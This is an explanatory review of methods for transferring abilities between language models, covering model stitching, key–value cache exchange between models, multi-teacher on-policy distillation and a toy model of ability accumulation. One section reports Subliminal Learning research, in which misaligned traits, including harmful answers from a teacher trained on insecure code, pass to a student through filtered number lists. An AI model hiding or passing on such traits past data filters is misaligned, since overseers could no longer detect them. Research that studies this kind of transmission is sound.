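In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the design proposed in 2023, in which the first layers of one model feed the last layers of another. They joined Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion weights, to RWKV, a recurrent network with 7.4 billion. A transformer keeps keys and values for all earlier tokens, whereas RWKV condenses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. With both networks frozen, a joined model runs the first layers of either one, converts the representations once, and runs the remaining layers of the other.

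The researchers deliberately chose an easy pair. Both networks have 32 layers, use lists of 4,096 numbers and split text into the same tokens. Both base models had trained on the same 825 GiB collection of English text, and the versions in the experiment had then trained on partly overlapping data to follow instructions.

The converter gives each network an encoder E, which turns a representation into a shared form, and a decoder D, which turns the shared form back. Training minimised

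‖D_A(z_A) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B) − x_B‖² + ‖z_A − z_B‖²

where x_A and x_B are the two networks' representations of the same token at the same layer, and z_A and z_B are their shared forms. The parts with D make the shared form keep enough information to rebuild each representation, and the last part pulls the two shared forms together. (The researchers also added random noise before decoding, so that the shared form could not shrink to a constant.) Nothing in the formula trains a conversion from A to B directly. That conversion comes from encoding with A's encoder and decoding with B's decoder, and a single converter serves all 32 layers in both directions.

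The converter has 268.5 million weights, 1.9% as many as the two networks together. Training takes about six operations per weight for each example, so training the converter on about 1.7 billion pairs of representations took about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the 825 GiB of text contain about 200 billion tokens and each network processed them once, training the two networks took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. By this rough estimate, training the converter took 0.02% of the original compute, far below the 1% in the challenge.

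The joined models worked, as their accuracy on two sets of science questions shows. Guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| 25 layers of Pythia, then 7 of RWKV | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 25 layers of RWKV, then 7 of Pythia | 47.0% | 51.1% |
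| First 5 layers of Pythia only | 26.8% | 30.5% |

The last row is a control in which Pythia's fifth layer feeds straight into its output step. It does little better than guessing, so the 27 layers of RWKV were computing with what they received from Pythia. In another control, the researchers shuffled the tokens so that the paired representations no longer matched. The converter predicted 56–59% of the variation in the other network's representations when the pairs were correct, but did worse than always predicting the average when they were shuffled.

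None of the joined models matched Pythia. Only one was significantly better than RWKV, on one test, and that advantage disappeared when the answers were scored differently. Much of the loss came from the converter. When the researchers encoded Pythia's representations after five layers and decoded them back into Pythia, with no second network involved, its SciQ score fell from 81.0% to 74.8%.

The joined model did much worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers had trained the converter on about 2,000 short passages from a collection of instructions and answers. On similar text, five layers of Pythia followed by RWKV had a perplexity of 3.85, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia articles, the same combination had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. Going from RWKV to Pythia, the perplexity was 93.9. A simple linear map with an added constant, fitted to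 Wikipedia text, reduced the 45.0 to 21.7, so more varied training would probably recover some of the lost quality, but perhaps not all of it.

In practice, the joined model saves memory because it has only five transformer layers and so stores 84.4% fewer keys and values than Pythia. But RWKV alone stores none and answers about as well. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether such a connection is possible, and that the scores measure how much ability the joined model retains, not whether it gains a new one.

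### One linear map between related models

Kotama and colleagues build on a simpler method from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). It joins a smaller and a larger model from the same family with two affine maps, one in each direction. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant. Chen and colleagues trained each map to reproduce the representations of the model it maps into, and required that mapping a representation to the other model and back change it little.

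They tried three pairs of models, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, in both directions. The joined networks could predict text, but all six did slightly or considerably worse than the smaller model alone. The best case, from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, had a loss of 3.08, while GPT-2 small alone had 3.07. Joining the early layers of the smaller Gemma to the late layers of the larger one gave a perplexity of about 27, compared with 12 and 11 for the two models on their own.

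The maps were more useful for moving researchers' tools from one model to the other. For example, adding a certain direction to a model's representations can make it answer in another language. Directions moved from the smaller Gemma to the larger one worked for some languages but poorly for others. Converting a network that separates a model's features and then training it further on the larger model took 30–50% less compute than training a new one from scratch.

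As with image networks, a close match between representations isn't always enough. Kotama and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Xin with small Pythia models, in which a linear map reproduced 88% of the variation in the receiver's representations. But replacing those representations with the converted ones made the receiver worse at multi-step reasoning problems.

### How far the challenge is settled

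These results show that a small trained connection lets frozen language models compute with each other's representations, even across architectures. This refutes the strongest sceptical answer, that different models can't work together without massive computation. CALM also shows that a large model can translate better when it is connected to a small one trained on the languages.

None of the experiments, however, joined an English-only model to a Japanese-only one. CALM's small model had been trained on translated sentences, and its large model could already handle many languages. NinaXander's converter and the affine maps were trained on pairs of representations of the same token in the same sentence. English and Japanese sentences don't offer such pairs, because they use different words in a different order. For example, the verb comes second in "I ate an apple" but last in the Japanese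 equivalent. A connection would have to let the Japanese model use information from anywhere in the English sentence, as CALM's attention does, and training it would require translated sentences. *Training Multilingual Machine Translation by Alternately Freezing Language-Specific Encoders-Decoders* (2020) describes an earlier line of work that gave every language its own encoder and decoder. People could combine these freely, but the parts fit together because they had been trained together.

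The objection about a translator trained from scratch is strong. One per cent of the compute used to train Pythia and RWKV is about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a 300-million-weight network on roughly 95 billion tokens. Translated text would probably run out before the compute did. Joining two models would then make most sense for languages with few translations, because each model could contribute what it had learned from untranslated text.

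The question no longer matters in practice for English and Japanese, because ordinary language models learn both. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) compares translations in pairs and converts the results to a ten-point scale. For English to Japanese, Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.99 and the openly available Qwen3-235B scored 9.85.

### Passing on stored attention states

A language model processes its whole input before it writes anything, and it stores the key and value of every token at every layer so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key–value cache, or KV cache. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let one model use another's cache in place of a written message. Both models read the same question. A trained network called a fuser then combines their caches, layer by layer:

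new cache = receiver's cache + gate × fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The gate is 1 in layers where the sender's contribution helps and 0 elsewhere. The method matches the two models' layers from the last one backwards. Where the models split the text differently, it pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of it. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser and its gates, on 500,000 general examples. For two models with about half a billion weights each, the fuser was nearly as large as either, with 478 million.

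For comparison, the sender wrote an analysis of the question and the receiver read it before answering. The table gives the average accuracy and time per question on four multiple-choice tests. The receiver was always Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 37.0% alone:

| Sender | Text | Cache | Time with text | Time with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
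| Qwen3-4B, base model | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

The method is faster because combining the caches takes less time than having the sender write text. In one test with the first pair, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens, while combining the caches took 90 milliseconds.

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the fuser was trained on half a million examples and the models that exchanged text had no extra training. Fine-tuning the receiver on the same examples, without a sender, raised its average to 41.5%. Connecting it through a fuser to a copy of itself raised it to 46.4%. Using Qwen2.5 as the sender raised it to 48.0%, so only about 1.5 of the 11 points required a second model. Fu and colleagues rightly conclude that the other model contributes something, but most of the improvement came from training and extra processing. They also found that larger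 receivers gained less, partly because they already had more of the sender's knowledge.

Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same input. This limits its use between agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), which usually have different information. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, instead send a summary of what the receiver doesn't yet have. In early experiments, their converter was about 4% of the fuser's size and 8.5 times faster than sending text when the inputs differed. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) combines both models' caches into one memory, from which each position in the receiver retrieves its own update. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) reports that passing caches between model families is faster and more accurate than sending text, and that the receiver doesn't have to process the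 sender's text.

Some methods avoid the training but work with fewer models. *Agent Primitives* (2026) passes caches only between agents that run the same model, the closest form of shared ancestry. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) uses a fixed formula to mix two caches, which must have the same dimensions.

Training a separate connection for each pair also takes a lot of work when there are many models. Ten models would need 90 connections, one for each combination of sender and receiver. If all ten could convert to and from one shared form, as NinaXander's two networks do, they would need only ten encoders and ten decoders. Fu and colleagues describe connecting many models efficiently as an open problem.

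### When text is not enough

The usual argument for exchanging internal states instead of tokens is that they can carry more information. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that one token carries about 15 bits and one internal representation about 40,000. The larger figure is roughly the space needed to store 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, so it measures storage, not how much of the content is useful to the receiving model.

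Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested how much a message's effect depends on its content. They studied agents that pass on their caches after reasoning without words, and replaced some messages with ones about a different problem from the same test. On competition mathematics, the right message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, but a message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points. On easier school problems, the right message made almost no difference to either model. The samples were small (40 to 100 problems), and the experiment didn't cover Cache-to-Cache, but it shows that an improved score alone is poor evidence that one model has learned something from another.

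Zhang and Emu also compared the sender's message with one the receiver had produced for itself with the same amount of computation. The sender's message was 10 points better for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, but no better for Qwen3-4B on school problems. Internal messages can therefore carry something useful from another agent, but not reliably.

Text has a further advantage when agents can reuse it. An agent that has worked out how to do a task can leave a skill file, a set of instructions that other agents load into their input when they need it. In Fu and colleagues' timings, a model took about 16 milliseconds to write each token but only about 0.1 milliseconds to read one. Nearly all the delay that caches avoid therefore comes from writing, and a skill file is written only once. A cache would save later readers very little time and take up far more space. Pythia's cache takes 512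 KiB per token, or about 500 MiB for a file of 1,000 tokens. People can also read and correct a skill file, and it still works after developers replace the base model, as long as the new model can follow the instructions. According to *Beyond tokens*, the field has settled on text where people need to oversee the result, and on internal messages for intermediate steps between agents.

The case for internal exchange is strongest when the sender can't put its information into words or the receiver couldn't read them. Exact positions in a picture are hard to describe, for example, and when the sender finds a sentence ambiguous, writing out one reading loses the others. The Japanese-only model is the extreme example, since it couldn't use English text at all. Two general-purpose language models that both know English rarely have this problem, and for them the measured advantage of internal exchange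 is mainly speed.

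## Distillation: combining specialists by training on their outputs

A skill file or a cache helps a model only while it is part of the input. For a model to keep what another model has learned, its own weights have to change. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). For years they used it mainly to make small copies of large models. In 2026, several companies used it to combine specialists into one model of the same size, which is also the aim of merging.

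### Learning from probabilities

Suppose a text begins "The dog chased the" and only three words can follow:

| | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the first row. The text continues with "cat", so training treats "ball" and "car" as equally wrong. The teacher's row also shows that "ball" is reasonable and "car" is not, so the student learns more from each token.

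Training also needs a measure of how far apart the student and teacher are. Many developers use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p_S × ln(p_S/p_T) over all the words, where p_S is the student's probability for a word and p_T the teacher's. Here that gives

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.208 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.347

The result is zero only if the two rows match. "Car" contributes most of it, because the student gives that word four times the probability the teacher does. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models' roles and mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to words the teacher rates as likely. With the reverse version, a student that can't match the teacher exactly tends to concentrate on the teacher's most likely words.

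### Why the student writes the text

In offline distillation, the simplest kind, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. The student therefore practices continuing only the teacher's text, but when it later works alone, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A student with a 1% chance of error at each token would finish a 500-token answer without errors only 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

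On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch:

1. The student gets a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer, and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

loss = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_w p_S(w | x, y₍before t₎) · ln[ p_S(w | x, y₍before t₎) / p_T(w | x, y₍before t₎) ]

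The inner sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, as it did over the three words above. Because the text is the student's own, the student learns what the teacher would do next after the student's mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, connects this to an older imitation learning method, in which an expert advises the learner on situations it has got itself into. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own text, but it often gives only one reward for a whole answer, while distillation compares the two models at every token.

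The inner sum takes a lot of computation because vocabularies are large. A faster version considers only the token the student wrote. In the example, that would give −0.69 for "cat", 0 for "ball" or 1.39 for "car". Over many samples, these average out to 0.347, but any single one can be far off. As Zhang points out, a bad result for "car" also doesn't show which word the student should have written instead.

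### Twelve specialists in one model

Three companies described versions of this procedure in 2026. Upstage used it for a Korean model with 250 billion weights (Upstage Solar Team, 2026, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*), Kuaishou used it for a programming model (KwaiKAT Team, 2026, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*), and DeepSeek used it for its general models (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

| Model | Teachers | What they specialise in |
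|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Mathematics, science, code; five kinds of work with tools; following instructions, human preferences, safety, declining to answer |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | 5 | Software engineering, general tool use, working in a terminal, web programming, general knowledge |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Various fields, including mathematics and programming |

Upstage first gave its base model general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained the twelve specialists separately, each with fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning in its own field. The team describes each specialist as excellent in its field but too unbalanced to release. In the last stage, the student answers prompts from all the fields, and the system sends each prompt and answer to the one specialist responsible for that prompt.

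Only one teacher scores each answer, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed for scoring. Memory is a bigger problem. Twelve models of this size don't fit on the processors together, so Upstage keeps one there and swaps in the others as needed. Solar Open 2's vocabulary also has 196,608 entries, and storing a teacher's probability for each entry at every token would take too much space. Instead, the teacher sends its last internal representation, a list of 4,096 numbers, from which the system recomputes the probabilities. DeepSeek uses a similar method and says it supports an effectively unlimited number of teachers.

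Upstage also chose not to reward correct answers during this stage. A reward might have let the student outdo its teachers, but the team only wanted it to match them. Without the reward, the student needs to answer each prompt only once, whereas a common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers per prompt.

### How much of the specialists' skill survives

The reports on Solar Open 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.5 give scores for the finished models but not for their specialists, so readers can't work out how much of each specialist's skill the student kept. DeepSeek says that distillation practically avoids the losses common in merging, but gives no figures for this in its account of the method.

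Liang and colleagues, whose six specialists at Kuaishou had merged so badly, do give figures. Their student started from the plain average of the original model and the specialists, and then learned from the specialists by on-policy distillation:

| Field | Original model | Specialist | Student | Share of specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 99.8% |
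| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 102.1% |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 99.7% |
| Understanding business content | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 99.5% |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 99.6% |
| Reasoning in the company's field | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 98.9% |

The last column makes the result look better than it is, because the original model already had 95% of the specialists' average score. Measured by recovery, the student kept 97.0% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 42% for the best merge. Perception raises that average, because the student improved more there than its teacher had. In the other five fields together, the student kept 90%, which is still an excellent result for one model of the original size.

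Chang and colleagues also distilled their five specialists in images and text, starting from the merged model. Fifty weight updates raised the model's average score from 67.6 to 69.8, compared with 70.9 for the best specialist in each field. The student kept 97 to 98% of the specialist's score in four fields and slightly exceeded it in the fifth, understanding physical surroundings. Overall, it recovered 91% of the specialists' improvement over the base model.

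The student's starting point had a large effect. When Chang and colleagues distilled the specialists into the base model instead, the student needed 200 updates to reach the score that merging had achieved without any training. Merging and distillation therefore work well together, because merging gives the student a rough version of each skill and distillation improves it.

Liang and colleagues' results also depended heavily on how they set up the training. They changed one part at a time in the main stage, before a short final stage for skills that lagged behind:

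| Set-up | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Complete main stage | 91% |
| Start from the original model, without merging | 71% |
| Random prompts instead of ones that only the specialist could answer | 77% |
| Equal weight for every token instead of every specialist | 61% |
| No frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher | 61% |
| Forward KL divergence | 45% |

With random prompts, the student imitated its teachers more closely but learned less, probably because the student and teachers already agreed on most of the answers. Giving every token equal weight favours fields with long answers. A typical answer had 5,400 tokens for business tasks with tools and 1,100 for perception. But the extra weight didn't help with business tasks, where the student did worse than the original model.

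Given these results, Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4 may not have kept as much as Liang and colleagues' student did. In the same experiment, a basic version of multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30%, less than the best merge.

### What it costs

Distillation adjusts the student's weights step by step, as fine-tuning does, but it takes far less training than retraining the whole model. Liang and colleagues' main stage took 550 GPU-hours and the final stage 35, which together come to about 18 hours on their 32 GPUs. The student wrote an estimated 100 to 200 million tokens, based on the number of prompts and the typical length of the answers, whereas Upstage trained the base model of Solar Open 2 on about 12 trillion.

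Liang and colleagues don't report how much computation the base model or the specialists took, so we can't calculate what fraction of that the distillation took. The shared training stages of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 1,900 times as many GPU-hours as this distillation, and the stages specific to Olmo 3 Instruct took 12 times as many. The comparison is rough because the Kuaishou model uses only about three billion of its weights for each token and so needs less computation.

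The 585 GPU-hours also exclude the search for a working set-up. Chang and colleagues used more than 60,000 GPU-hours to run and evaluate over 150 experiments. Other developers can reuse what they learned, but Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a set-up that works for one group of specialists may do badly with another.

The largest omission is probably the specialists' own training, which benefits only one student. Distillation mainly saves time and reduces coordination, because separate teams can develop skills in parallel. It may also give better results than training on everything at once. A model that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on data from all five fields scored below the specialist in every field, although the specialists had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

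### Teachers with a different history

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, found that distillation can fail even if the teachers and the student share a starting model. They trained five specialists from a version of Qwen3-4B. The specialists in medicine, law and tool use learned from written examples, while those in finance and following instructions learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers then distilled all five into the starting model, and also tried a method that combines distillation with repeated merging:

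| Field | Starting model | Specialist | Plain distillation | With repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 69.5 | 80.7 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Law | 61.8 | 73.4 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| Tool use | 5.3 | 66.7 | 7.9 | 69.3 |
| Finance | 59.1 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 24.9 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 57.8 |

Plain distillation nearly matched the two specialists trained by reinforcement learning but passed on almost nothing from the specialists in medicine and tool use. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives sometimes, so a teacher trained this way can usefully score the student's own text. Training on written examples can teach a specialist a method that the student would never produce on its own. That specialist then scores text unlike anything it would write, and its scores may not lead the student to the new method.

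Liang and colleagues measured this difference in the same setting by checking how many of the student's 32 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's 32 most likely. The overlap was 66–69% for medicine, law and tool use, compared with 77% for following instructions and 84% for finance.

Kim and colleagues' remedy starts with an average of all the specialists. After every 25 updates, they test the student in each field. Where it has recovered 60% or less of the specialist's improvement, they add 0.3 times that specialist's task vector. Average recovery over the five fields rose from 43% to 87%, compared with 59% when the student was instead fine-tuned on text from all the teachers before distillation.

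These figures may somewhat understate how well plain distillation works. When Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment, it scored 52.6 in tool use instead of 7.9. They compared the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and grouped the rest together, while Kim and colleagues used an estimate that required less computation. A noisy training signal may therefore have caused part of the original failure.

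Long answers cause a related problem. The KwaiKAT Team found that on long programming tasks, the student's text can drift so far from the teacher's training data that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable. The team therefore starts with offline distillation to bring the student closer to its teachers. During on-policy distillation, it gives less weight to tokens where the student's and teacher's top predictions differ, and ignores the rest of an answer if they differ for too long.

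Repeated merging requires models with shared ancestry, and Liang and colleagues likewise tested only specialists that had the student's architecture and starting model. Their results are good evidence that one developer can combine its own specialists, but not that distillation transfers skills equally well between unrelated models.

### Skills that no teacher protects

The loss in on-policy distillation depends only on how well the student matches its teachers on the chosen prompts. If none of the prompts exercise an older skill, the loss doesn't prevent that skill from getting worse. According to Liang and colleagues, Nvidia addressed this when training Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered.

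Liang and colleagues similarly used a frozen copy of the merged starting point as an extra teacher on prompts that the original model could already answer. Without it, the student kept drifting away from its starting point, and its general reasoning score fell to 73.1, below the original model's 75.3, even though one of the specialists taught general reasoning. The experiment didn't measure skills outside the six fields, so the loss there could be smaller or larger.

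Improving one skill can also damage another. After the main stage, the student still lagged behind the specialist in general reasoning, so Liang and colleagues merged that specialist into the student again. Reasoning in the company's own field fell to 96.6% of its specialist's score when only a frozen copy of the student supervised the other skills. The researchers had to bring back that field's specialist as a teacher to limit the damage.

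They say they have since used the method internally with dozens of specialists, but they have published no scores. They also found that training long enough for the slowest skills came to require a lot of compute, and that dividing the training among the fields mattered more. It is therefore still unclear how many skills one model can combine this way.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Studies disagree about whether on-policy distillation works better than offline distillation. According to Chang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, whose merged models kept most of their specialists' gains, found that carefully tuned offline distillation did as well as on-policy distillation. Liang and colleagues found that offline distillation did worse, recovering only 11% or 24%, depending on the version.

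Liang and colleagues explain this as they explained their poor merging results, by how far their specialists had moved from the starting model.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to offline distillation. Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates for every method that involved training, while Xie and colleagues' finding is about offline distillation with settings tuned for it. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, learning from the student's own text also made only a modest difference by itself, with basic on-policy distillation recovering 30%. Most of the rest came from the merged starting point, better prompts, balanced training and the extra teacher. A developer whose specialists are close to the starting model could reasonably try merging first and distil only if the merged model falls short.

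### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on more than its developers intend, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

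Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Another teacher had learned to write insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models.

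The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't encode the preference in a form that any model could learn from. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training it on them, didn't pass on the preference either.

A model with two weights shows how shared ancestry could produce the effect. Suppose its liking for owls depends on the first weight, while the numbers it writes depend on the sum of both. Training a teacher to like owls raises the first weight by 0.2, which also raises the sum by 0.2. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights then learns to match the teacher's numbers. The numbers don't show which weight changed, so training raises both by 0.1. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers. If the liking for owls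 and the numbers depended on different weights, the same training would leave the student's liking for owls unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let τ be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each output reacts to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJτ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by τ entry by entry and adding the results gives

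η‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof covers one small step from shared weights, not a whole training run.

They also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it extra outputs unrelated to digits, and trained a student with the same starting weights to imitate only those outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of real digits correctly without having trained on any. In this case a useful ability passed through unrelated data, though far less completely than in ordinary distillation.

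Later work confirmed the effect but found it fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Ignoring those tokens in training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. That can't explain the digit experiment, which didn't use LoRA, but it could mean that language models pass on traits less readily under full fine-tuning.

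In multi-teacher distillation, the teachers and the student share the common ancestry that the effect requires. The student also trains on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information about the teacher than a list of numbers does. An unwanted habit of the mathematics specialist could therefore reach the student through prompts about mathematics alone. Filtering the text might not prevent this, because the student writes the text and the habit would pass through the teacher's probabilities.

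## Whether transfer speeds up AI progress

Merging and distillation can combine several specialist models for a small fraction of what a new base model costs. Whether this saving accelerates progress depends on how the cost of combining models changes as abilities accumulate, and on whether developers can keep the old abilities when they replace the model.

### A model of accumulation

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer has a budget B for each generation of its base model. Adding a new ability costs a, and carrying an old one over to the next base model costs p. If the developer first carries over all n abilities it already has and spends the rest on new ones, then

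change in n = (B − pn) / a

With B = 100, a = 10 and p = 2, this gives:

| Generation | Spent on old abilities | New abilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 5.1 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 1.3 | 44.6 |

The total levels off at B/p = 50, where carrying over the old abilities uses up the whole budget. If carrying them over used none of the budget, the developer would add 10 abilities every generation, and the total would grow without limit but at a constant pace.

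Halving a, the cost of learning an ability, gets the developer to 50 abilities sooner but does not raise the limit, while halving p raises the limit to 100. Replacing the base model twice as often on the same yearly budget would lower it to 25, because each generation would get half the money.

For growth to accelerate, the abilities must help pay for later ones. Suppose each ability adds b to the next budget, by earning money or by doing some of the research:

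change in n = (B + (b − p)n) / a

With b = 1, the total still levels off at 100. With b = 3, it grows from 10 to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and each generation adds 10% more abilities than the previous one did. So for growth to speed up, the feedback has to exceed what it takes to carry abilities over.

The other possible feedback is that each ability reduces the resources needed to add the next one. With p = 0, halving these resources (a) once would double the pace to 20 abilities per generation, where it would stay. For the pace to keep rising, a would have to keep falling.

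### Whether later abilities cost less

Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks. Researchers in this field ask whether the model forgets the old tasks, and also whether what it learned from them helps with new ones. One can measure that help as

saving = examples a fresh network needs ÷ examples an experienced one needs

İnce and colleagues' work on new senses is some of the best evidence that later abilities can take less data to add. For molecules, SEMI needed 32 examples, while a new projector needed about 2,000, roughly 60 times as many. But at that rate, a developer would have to add about 390 new senses before the examples saved equaled the 772,000 used to prepare SEMI. This count slightly understates SEMI's advantage, because captioned photographs are much easier to find than captioned molecules.

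SEMI doesn't retrain its hypernetwork on the senses it adds, so the tenth new sense should need about as many examples as the first. Similarly, Doc-to-LoRA's generator uses the same compute to turn the ten-thousandth document into an adapter as it did for the first. In the accumulation model, both methods lower a once, but a doesn't keep falling as n grows. Retraining the hypernetwork on everything added so far might make a keep falling, but this wasn't tried in either experiment.

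There is also evidence that adding an ability takes more work as a model gains abilities. When Liang and colleagues at Kuaishou strengthened one skill in their distilled model, another declined until they brought its specialist back as a teacher. Each addition may therefore require some work to protect every earlier ability. If a new ability took 10 units of work plus 1 for each ability the model already had at the start of the generation, the total number of abilities would be 10, 15, 19 and 22.4 over successive generations, even with p = 0.

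This matters less if protecting existing abilities takes little compute, as it did in that experiment. Distilling six specialists took 585 GPU-hours in total, and the team says it has since used the method with dozens. A developer could probably add many abilities before protection became the main use of compute. But the compute needed for protection still rises with each addition, and acceleration would require it to fall.

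### What carries over to the next base model

Converting a learned update to a new base model usually loses about half the gain or more, whereas training the new model on the original examples recovers all of it. A developer's most durable assets are therefore mostly outside the weights. They include training examples, text that earlier models wrote, and reinforcement learning environments, which are programs that give a model tasks and check its work. Developers can reuse all of these with any model that can process them.

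The figures for Olmo 3 allow a rough estimate of p. Failed runs and experiments made up 82% of that project's compute. If a developer could transfer an ability by repeating only the successful runs, the transfer would take about 18% of the compute used to develop it. With a = 10, that gives p = 1.8 and a ceiling of about 56 abilities. If the developer had to repeat the whole search, p would equal a and the ceiling would be 10. The true value of p is probably between 1.8 and 10, because a training set-up that works for one model can do badly with another.

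Reusing generated text can save a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 project spent 4.9 million GPU-hours generating training data, more than four times as many as it spent on the shared training stages of its 32-billion-weight model, though the two used different types of processor. The next generation of models could train on the same text, but developers might prefer to generate new text because a better model could write better examples.

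Old models can also act as teachers for new ones, as one did when Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra. This preserves an ability even if nobody kept the training examples it came from, but the new model has to be trained on suitable prompts.

Some developers reuse weights, as Kuaishou did with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Physical Intelligence did with Google's PaliGemma. As long as a developer keeps training the same weights, old adapters and task vectors may still work, so p may be low. p rises when the developer changes the architecture or trains a base model from random weights.

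The 2023 complaint that developers throw their old systems away is only partly right. A developer can discard the weights and still keep much of what went into them. Knowledge accumulates this way, but each new model still has to learn from the material through training, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing transfer with other ways of improving AI requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model as much as a given technique does.

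Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 10 points on a test, and that a technique adds 7 points without retraining. Its compute-equivalent gain is

10^(7/10) ≈ 5

If ten times the compute added only 5 points on another test, the same 7-point gain would equal about 25 times the compute (10^(7/5) ≈ 25). A technique can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain either because it raises the score a lot or because extra compute raises it little.

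Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance on the relevant benchmark as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

These figures are for 2023 models. Developers now build many of the same techniques into ordinary training, so one can't apply another factor of five to a current model. Fine-tuning can also require more resources now, as the 8% figure for Olmo 3 Think shows.

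The survey also says little about transfer between networks. It covers five kinds of technique:

- using tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work over several steps
- choosing the best of several solutions
- generating training data

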